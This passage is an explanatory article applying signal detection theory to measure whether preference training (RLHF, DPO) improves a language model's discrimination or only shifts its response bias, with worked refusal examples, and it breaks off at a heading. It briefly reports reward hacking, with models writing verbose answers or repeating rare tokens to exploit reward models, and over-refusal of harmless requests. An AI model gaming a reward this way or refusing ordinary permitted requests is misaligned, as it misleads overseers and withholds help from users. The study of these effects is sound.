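# Separating discrimination from bias when measuring what preference training changed

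## What preference training does and why a better score is ambiguous

Preference training is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then pushes the model towards responses like it. Most leading chat models have gone through some version of this, and some score has usually gone up afterwards. The model may now separate good responses from bad ones, or dangerous requests from innocent ones, more accurately. Or it may only have shifted its behaviour in one direction across the board, such as by refusing more or writing longer responses, a shift that happens to raise the score. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer decides whether a signal is present, has separate measures for the ability to tell two classes apart (discrimination) and the lean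 towards one answer (response bias).

### How a model assigns a likelihood to a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The likelihood of a whole response is the product of these probabilities, each one taking account of the prompt and of all the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

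Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.36. A response of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a likelihood of about 4 in 10²⁰. Long responses therefore tend to have low likelihoods whatever their quality. Because these numbers get so small, people usually add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The model writes a response by drawing one token after another from the same probabilities.

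### From pretraining to preference training

Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining alone, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

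Post-training covers everything after that. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example conversations with the same next-token objective but computes the loss only on the response tokens. Preference training usually follows. It starts from a checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training), and a frozen copy of that checkpoint serves as the reference model, the baseline for measuring every later change. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers.

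The proportions of data used at each stage have changed a great deal. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 SFT examples, 33,000 prompts with comparisons and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialists for different domains and then distil them into a single model. Comparing a pretrained model with the final released chat model therefore measures the effect of the whole sequence, and the difference can't be attributed to preference training without checkpoints from in between.

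### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the classic procedure, in which the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers say which they prefer. Most popular datasets now use a strong model as the rater. According to Lambert, the chosen responses for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected responses came from one with 0.6 billion. The label on a pair shows which response won, but not why. The two responses often differ in length, tone and formatting as well as in the quality the developer cares about, and the model can learn any of these differences.

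A reward model turns the pairs into a score. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers took the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response. The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

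$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gap $r(y_c) - r(y_r)$ between the scores of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ determines the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

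Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

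The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes to prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the average, over the model's own responses, of their log-likelihood under the trained model minus their log-likelihood under the reference model. Beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Even with the penalty, a higher score may not mean better responses. Lambert lists models that learned to write verbose, confident answers that scored well but helped no more than before,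 and models that repeated rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies each response's likelihood under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the model: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from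 preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad (i = c, r)$$

Training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset $D$, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The logarithm is natural, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model. $\Delta_c$ is the log of how many times more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and $\Delta_r$ is the same for the rejected response. The implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses are $\beta\Delta_c$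 and $\beta\Delta_r$, and the reward margin is $\beta\Delta_c - \beta\Delta_r$.

At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If beta is 0.1 and training raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the margin becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. With beta at 0.5, a combined shift of 2 instead of 10 would give the same loss, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point. With beta at 0.1, the loss is also 0.31 if both log-likelihoods fall, the chosen response's by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. Lambert notes that both likelihoods often fall in practice.

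DPO uses fewer computing resources than RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO keeps two models in memory, compared with four for RLHF. DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, while RLHF scores new ones that the model writes during training.

### The same rise in refusals from two different changes

Suppose a developer tests a chat model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and counts the refusals before training and after each of two alternative kinds of training, A and B. The figures are invented. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered.

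| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 75% |
| After training A | 169 of 200 (84.5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | about 77% |
| After training B | 169 of 200 (84.5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | about 90% |

A and B do equally well on harmful requests, but only B makes the model clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model rates how dangerous each request appears and refuses those above a threshold, training A could leave every rating unchanged and simply lower the threshold. The model would then refuse another 49 harmful requests and another 40 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold cannot produce B's figures, because it cannot raise refusals of harmful requests while reducing refusals of harmless ones. In signal detection theory, the threshold's position is the criterion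 (c), and the distance between the two classes is the sensitivity (d'). A moves the criterion and leaves the sensitivity at about 1.5, while B raises the sensitivity to about 2.8.

Balanced accuracy rose under training A as well, because the threshold was poorly placed before training. The model originally answered 80 harmful requests and refused 20 harmless ones, making 100 errors. After training A, it answers 31 harmful requests and refuses 60 harmless ones, making 91 errors. The better-placed threshold is a real improvement on this test, but it isn't evidence of better discrimination, and the improvement depends on the mix of requests. If nine in ten requests were harmless, the same change would reduce the share of correct decisions from 87% to about 71%.

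"Bias" here means a response tendency, in this case a readiness to refuse, not social prejudice. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the word in the same sense to study how well models predict their own refusals, where a negative criterion means that a model leans towards predicting a refusal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the scheme outside safety, to the question of when a model should act, and counts acting at the wrong moment as a false alarm.

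Something like training A seems to have happened in 2023, when several chat models became notorious for refusing innocent requests. Llama 2's chat model, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, because the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation) also shaped such refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) scored refusals as in the example, with unsafe requests as the signals, and found that changing the prompt, without any training, affected bias more than discrimination. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes from models' judgments of texts that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. Two checkpoints tested under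 different prompts may therefore differ in criterion because of the prompts rather than their training.

We don't yet know whether real preference training looks more like A or more like B. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO teaches models to behave and not to believe. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and found that its internal states moved in nearly the same direction for every prompt. A shifted threshold could produce this result, but so could better discrimination, because their measure of agreement, cosine similarity, compares directions and ignores distances. If training moved the internal states far toward refusal for harmful requests and hardly at all for harmless ones, the directions would still agree, even though the model had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

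### Judging, ranking and producing

So far, "telling good from bad" has meant at least three things. A model can judge a response it is shown by answering a question such as "Is this correct?", rank responses by giving the better one a higher likelihood, or produce good responses itself. Refusal in the example concerns what the model produces, so a model might label all 400 requests correctly when asked which are harmful and still refuse 60 harmless ones.

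The likelihood a model assigns to an answer can easily disagree with its judgment of whether that answer is correct. *RankAlign* (2025) describes a model that gives "fruit" as the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" but answers No when asked whether olives are fruit. One cause is that likelihood also reflects how common a wording is. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that "heart attack" will outscore a rarer name for the same condition, though both are correct. The same paper shows wrong answers with much higher likelihoods than right ones, partly because the wrong answers were short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

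*The Future of Facts* (2026) compares judging and producing to recognition and recall in human memory. It also cites cases in which models are better at producing answers than at checking them, although one might expect checking to be easier. Comparisons between finished models suggest that the two abilities are only loosely connected. In *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, the stronger answerer was not always the stronger checker. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two abilities under standard evaluation, but a much stronger one when the judging drew on the model's own answer.

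Training experiments give stronger evidence, because they deliberately change one ability and measure the effect on the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which is not preference training. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions. Training to solve changed the models' accuracy in judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points, respectively. Training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, and these models solved problems about as well as the ones trained to solve them. However, accuracy depends on a model's threshold for answering "correct" as well as on how well it discriminates. Each training batch for the judges held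 as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, so part of the gain could come from a better-placed threshold.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that, in preference training, teaching a model to judge may also improve its responses. A single model wrote responses, judged them and then judged its own judgments. It was trained on preference pairs of judgments as well as pairs of responses. In the later rounds, its responses beat a baseline's more often than those of a comparison model that had no training in judging.

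A model can also get better at producing preferred responses without getting better at ranking them. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that well-known models trained with RLHF or DPO gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of cases on common preference datasets. While a model was close to its reference model, this ranking accuracy rose and fell with its win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its responses. Once training had moved the model further from the reference, the two moved in opposite directions.

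## Signal detection measures and how to compute them

Statisticians and perception researchers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s. It applies whenever someone must answer yes or no based on uncertain evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported a problem.

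### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces one number, the evidence, and that the observer answers "yes" when this number exceeds a threshold. In the refusal example, the evidence is how dangerous a request appears, and the model refuses requests that appear dangerous enough. Harmful requests appear more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but both classes vary. A question about killing a Linux process may appear more dangerous than a polite request for a poison, and then no threshold can separate the classes without errors.

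In the standard version, the evidence in each class follows a normal distribution, and both distributions have the same standard deviation. The units are arbitrary, so harmless requests can have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean for harmful requests is then d' by definition. If the threshold lies at $k$, the false-alarm rate $F$ and the hit rate $H$ are

$$F = \Phi(-k), \qquad H = \Phi(d' - k)$$

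where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The inverse function, $z$, turns a share back into a position, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Applying it to both equations gives $z(F) = -k$ and $z(H) = d' - k$, and subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The midpoint between the two means lies at $d'/2$. The criterion is the distance from there to the threshold:

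$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

At c = 0, the model wrongly answers the same share of harmful requests as it wrongly refuses of harmless ones. A positive c means that it leans towards answering, and a negative c that it leans towards refusing. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. For the refusal example, the formulas give:

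| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After training A | 84.5% | 30% | 1.02 | −0.52 | 1.54 | −0.25 |
| After training B | 84.5% | 4% | 1.02 | −1.75 | 2.77 | 0.37 |

Under training A, c shifts by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and d' rises by 0.01 only because requests come in whole numbers. Under training B, c falls slightly even though the model refuses fewer harmless requests than before. This happens because the threshold, measured from the harmless mean, rose from 1.28 to 1.75, while the midpoint between the harmless and harmful means rose further, from 0.77 to 1.38. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, defines c as the threshold's distance from the noise mean, which here is the harmless mean. Training B therefore makes the threshold stricter by Landy's definition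 and slightly laxer by the one used here. A change in c is easy to interpret only when d' stays roughly constant.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* describes two finished models that differ much as the first two rows do. On When2Call, a benchmark about when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, so they are about equally good at separating examples where they should call the tool from those where they should not. However, Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

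A criterion of zero isn't the right setting for every purpose. Landy derives the threshold with the best average outcome from how common each class is and what each error costs. Measured from the midpoint, it lies at

$$c_{\mathrm{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If nine in ten requests were harmless and both errors were equally bad, the best c for the model before training would be about 1.43. The model would then decide correctly 91% of the time, but it would comply with three quarters of the harmful requests. If a miss were instead nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best c would be 0. A shift in the criterion alone can therefore be what a developer wanted.

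### Rates of 0 or 1

A model that refuses none of the 200 harmless requests has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The log-linear correction avoids the infinite value by adding 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to the number of requests in each class. The false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/201, or about 0.25%. If the model also refuses 169 of the 200 harmful requests, its corrected d' is 3.82.

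The 0.5 is only a convention, and in such cases the result depends on it. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, also tried replacing counts of zero with 0.0001, which would give a d' of 5.9 here. Zero false alarms are evidence that a model discriminates well, but they provide little information about how well.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, used simulations to compare the log-linear correction with its main alternative, which replaces rates of 0 with 1/(2N) and rates of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, and leaves other rates unchanged. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true value and their average was always too low, while the alternative could err in either direction. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative's average estimate was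 0.56. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, still use the alternative, partly because of an objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically lax observers. Language models can be that biased, however. *Represented but misread* makes allowance for models that give the same answer to at least 98% of the texts, because their criterion is close to its limit and can hardly move.

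With both corrections, the highest possible d' also depends on the number of test cases. Under the log-linear rule, a perfect score gives a d' of about 4.0 with 20 cases per class and 5.6 with 200. Miller simulated experiments in which every participant had a true d' of 2.56, but half had 20 trials per class and half had 80. The group with fewer trials had a significantly higher d' on a standard test in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with an expected 2.5%. It is safest to test every checkpoint on the same number of cases.

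### How certain a change in d' is

Even with moderate rates, d' is an estimate from a limited number of requests. Suero and colleagues give the usual approximation for its standard error, which dates from 1967:

$$\mathrm{SE}(d') \approx \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{N_s\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{N_n\,\varphi(z(F))^2}}$$

$N_s$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of signal and non-signal cases, and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. For the model before training, the two terms under the root are 0.0080 and 0.0146, so the standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval for d' is about 1.24 to 1.83. The standard error of c is half that of d'. Miller found such intervals quite accurate for values of d' up to 2.5, with at least 50 to 100 cases per class. Beyond that range the formula can badly overstate the error, and Suero and colleagues recommend Miller's exact calculation instead.

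Measuring the effect of training on discrimination requires a confidence interval for the change in d'. If the errors in the two tests were independent, the standard error of the change under training A would be 0.21, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The true d' could then have risen or fallen by about 0.4 without the test detecting it. The change in c, −0.76 with a standard error of 0.10, is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. A study of this size can therefore show that the criterion moved, but it cannot rule out a moderate change in discrimination.

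The errors aren't independent, because both checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, and a request that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Some of the chance variation therefore cancels in the difference. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing a new set of prompts at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, computing d' for both checkpoints on that set, and recording the difference. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

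The width of the interval also depends on whether prompts are resampled singly or in groups. A test set with 20 requests in ten wordings each has fewer than 200 independent cases, so resampling single prompts would make the interval too narrow. *Represented but misread*, which compares models before and after post-training, resamples whole groups, each made up of a human text and all the AI texts derived from it. Multiple responses from a model to the same prompt should be kept together for the same reason.

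### From one threshold to many

A pair of refusal rates describes a model at a single threshold. A graded measure of the evidence lets the evaluator try every threshold on its scale. With people, researchers usually ask for confidence ratings, and a five-point scale provides four thresholds. With a language model, they can often read the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and each test case's value can serve as a threshold.

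The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. The model before training and the model after training A fall at two points on the same curve. The model after training B lies well above that curve, which has a hit rate of only 41% at the same false-alarm rate, 4%.

The area under the curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random signal case has more evidence than a random non-signal case. Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips. Each strip corresponds to one value of the evidence. Its height is the share of signal cases at that value, and its width is the share of non-signal cases below it. Adding up the products gives the chance that a non-signal case falls below a signal case. Under the standard assumptions, the difference between two such cases has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of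 $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

The AUC in the example is about 0.86 before training and after training A, and 0.97 after training B.

The AUC depends only on how the model's scores rank the cases. A model that answers "human" to every text has no usable hit rate, but its log-odds of answering "AI" may still be higher for AI texts than for human ones, so *Represented but misread* computes d' from the AUC. Differences too small to change any answer still count toward this d', so a high value doesn't guarantee good decisions.

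### When one class varies more than the other

So far both classes have had the same spread. If the evidence for harmful requests has a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while harmless requests keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then $z(H) = (\mu - k)/\sigma$ and $z(F)$ is still $-k$. Eliminating the threshold gives a straight line:

$$z(H) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma} + s\, z(F), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

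Its slope, the z-ROC slope, is the ratio of the two standard deviations. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), where correct answers are the signals, a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The matching measure of sensitivity, $d_a$, divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads:

$$d_a = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\big[z(H) - s\,z(F)\big]$$

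With equal variances it reduces to d'. For normal distributions it also equals $\sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$, so a d' computed from the AUC accounts for unequal variances.

Ignoring unequal variances can make a shift in the threshold look like a loss of discrimination. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, work through a case where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1.5 and $d_a$ is 1.18. If the case described refusals, a model with a strict threshold at 1 would refuse 63% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests, and the ordinary formula would give a d' of 1.33. If only the threshold moved, to a lax −1, the model would refuse 95% and 84%, and d' would drop to 0.67.

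d' can also stay the same when discrimination has changed. If $\sigma$ were 1.5 in the refusal example, the figures for training A would mean that $d_a$ had risen from 1.30 to 1.61. We can't tell which reading is right from a single pair of rates, because the model now has three unknowns and the pair gives only two numbers.

Language models do show unequal variances, at least on one task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three finished models answer factual questions, with correct answers as the signals and the average log-likelihood per token as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which differed in model, dataset and sampling temperature. At the standard temperature on one dataset, it was 0.78 for the pretrained Llama-3-8B and 0.63 for the post-trained version. If post-training alters the spread of the evidence as well as its mean, equal-variance d'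 is a risky basis for comparing checkpoints. This is only one pair of models, however, and the comparison covers all of post-training. (Cacioli's paper prints the formula for $d_a$ with s attached to z(H), but s belongs on z(F), as above.)

### Values of d' below zero

A d' of zero means that the evidence doesn't separate the classes, and a negative d' means that it ranks them in the wrong order. A tutorial called *Signal Detection* illustrates this with a construction worker who claims that noise has left him totally deaf. In a hearing test, he reports a tone on 10% of the trials that contain one and on 50% of the silent trials, which gives a d' of −1.28. A deaf person would score near zero, so the worker must have heard the tones and avoided reporting them.

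If the variances are equal and d' is zero or more, a uniform bias cannot push the hit rate below the false-alarm rate. A general readiness to refuse raises both rates, but the hit rate stays at least as high as the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov name two mundane causes to rule out first, sampling error and observers who mix up the two responses. With language models, miscoded answer labels would look like such a mix-up.

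Unequal variances create a further exception when d' comes from a single pair of rates. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1.5, a model with a very lax threshold of −2 refuses 95% of harmful and 98% of harmless requests. This gives a d' of −0.33, even though harmful requests still have more evidence on average and the AUC is 0.61. Adding a constant to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so an AUC reliably below 0.5 is much better evidence of a reversed ordering than a negative d' from one pair of rates. The negative values in *Represented but misread* are of this kind.

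### Choices to make before applying the theory to a model

An evaluator has to decide which cases count as signals, which response counts as "yes", what number represents the evidence, and which cases go into the test. Four studies made these choices as follows:

| Study | What it compared | Signal | "Yes" response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | Prompts, without training | Unsafe request | Refusal | Not observed |
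| *Sensitivity or Criterion?* | Finished models, steering and further training | Case in which acting is right | Acting | Not observed on existing benchmarks, computed by a rule on its own |
| *Represented but misread* | Models before and after post-training | AI-written text | "AI" | Log-odds of "AI" against "human" |
| Cacioli | Finished models at several temperatures | Correct answer | Confidence above a cut-off | Average log-likelihood per token |

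Cacioli describes this use of the theory as functional, meaning that it breaks performance into parts without requiring a model to literally contain a threshold.

Counting answers to harmless requests as hits and answers to harmful ones as false alarms leaves d' unchanged and only reverses the sign of c. The ratio of harmful to harmless requests doesn't affect either measure, because each rate uses only one class of request.

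Both d' and c depend on which requests the evaluator uses. Suppose an evaluator replaces the 200 harmless requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the model before training refuses 30% of them. Its d' falls from 1.53 to 0.78 and its c from 0.51 to 0.14, although neither the model nor its threshold has changed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* concludes that criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable. Evaluators should therefore test both checkpoints on the same requests.

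The criterion also reflects preferences unrelated to the evidence, such as a liking for one answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* checked 16 models by rewording its questions so that "No" meant acting. Four had a strong preference for the word "No" and a nearly neutral threshold, while the other 12 remained reluctant to act. *Represented but misread* guards against a similar preference for an answer's position by averaging over both orders of the options.

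Scoring errors can look like poor discrimination. Cacioli had a sample of answers checked by hand and found that the automatic scoring had marked 30% of the correct ones as wrong, often because they were wordy. Errors like these mix correct answers in with the incorrect ones, which lowers the measured sensitivity. If preference training makes a model wordier, its d' could fall for this reason alone.

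### Calibration error

Many evaluations report the expected calibration error instead. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by the model's stated or implied confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average, not whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but also no discrimination. If a model gives 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, its confidence separates them perfectly, but its calibration error is close to 50 percentage points when half its answers are wrong.

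Cacioli's real example is less clear. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lower calibration error, 0.089 against 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but Mistral had the higher $d_a$, 1.97 against 1.39. Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better. However, Llama had the higher AUC, 0.77 against 0.71, and Mistral's $d_a$ dropped to about 1.5 when Cacioli divided the scores into bins differently, so we can't yet tell which model discriminates better.

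### Choosing between two responses

Picking the better response in a preference pair is a different task, which psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice. If the observer picks the response with more evidence, the choice is correct whenever the better response outscores the worse one. Its accuracy is therefore

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

the same expression as for the AUC. An accuracy of 60%, which the well-known models tested by Chen, Malladi and colleagues did not reach when ranking chosen above rejected responses, corresponds to a d' of only 0.36. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to 0.95.

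Forced choice is appealing because a shared threshold cancels, as does a constant added to every reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Anything else that raises the scores of both responses to a prompt equally, such as an easy topic, also cancels. Accuracy within pairs can therefore be higher than an AUC that compares chosen responses to some prompts with rejected responses to others. The two are equal only if the scores in a pair vary independently.

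A judge's preference for one position still affects accuracy after averaging over both orders. For example, a judge with a d' of 0.36 who adds one standard deviation to whichever response comes first is right in 83% of pairs when the better response comes first and in 33% when it comes second. The average is 58%, so close to the unbiased 60% that the bias is hard to detect from the average alone. Comparing the results for the two orders reveals the bias and allows a correction. If choosing the first response counts as "yes", the hit rate is 83% and the false-alarm rate is 67%. The difference between their z-scores is 0.51, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ recovers the d' of 0.36. The division is necessary because, as Landy shows, two pieces of evidence separate the two orders by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as one piece separates the two classes.

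Swapping the order of the two responses does not correct for a preference for longer responses, because each response keeps its length. If the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of pairs, a judge who always picks the longer response scores 60%, which gives a d' of 0.36. That judge can tell chosen from rejected responses to this extent, but cannot recognize quality.

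## Whether the model ranks chosen responses above rejected ones

An evaluator can give a language model a forced-choice test without having it generate an answer. The evaluator computes the likelihood of both responses in a preference pair and counts the pair as correct if the chosen response has the higher likelihood. The share of correct pairs is the ranking accuracy. For a model trained with DPO, the evaluator can also compute the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The two accuracies can differ widely for the same model and the same pairs.

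### Likelihood and change in likelihood

Both accuracies depend on the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods, under the trained model and under the reference model:

$$\delta_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The unit is the nat. One nat is a factor of about 2.7, and 20 nats are a factor of nearly half a billion.

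The model ranks a pair correctly if $\delta_\theta$ is above zero. The reward margin equals $\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the chosen response has the higher implicit reward if $\delta_\theta$ is above $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If training moves the chosen response from 20 nats behind the rejected one to 5 nats behind, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy. The reverse is true if training shrinks a lead of 5 nats to 2. The reference model has no reward accuracy, because all its margins are zero, but an evaluator can compare its ranking accuracy with the trained model's.

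Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are both forced-choice results, so $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{accuracy})$ applies to both, but they use different evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally distributed across pairs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30 nats, and that training adds an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Reward accuracy depends only on the amount training added, so it is $\Phi(10/10)$, or 84%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.41. Ranking accuracy also depends on the likelihood differences that existed before training, which obscure most of the effect of training in this example. It is $\Phi(10/\sqrt{30^2+10^2})$, or 62%, which gives a $d'$ of 0.45.

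Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because people sample responses from the trained model and not from its ratio to the reference model. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, after DPO, the trained model's ordering and the ratio's ordering agreed on only about half of all pairs.

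### Scores of well-known models

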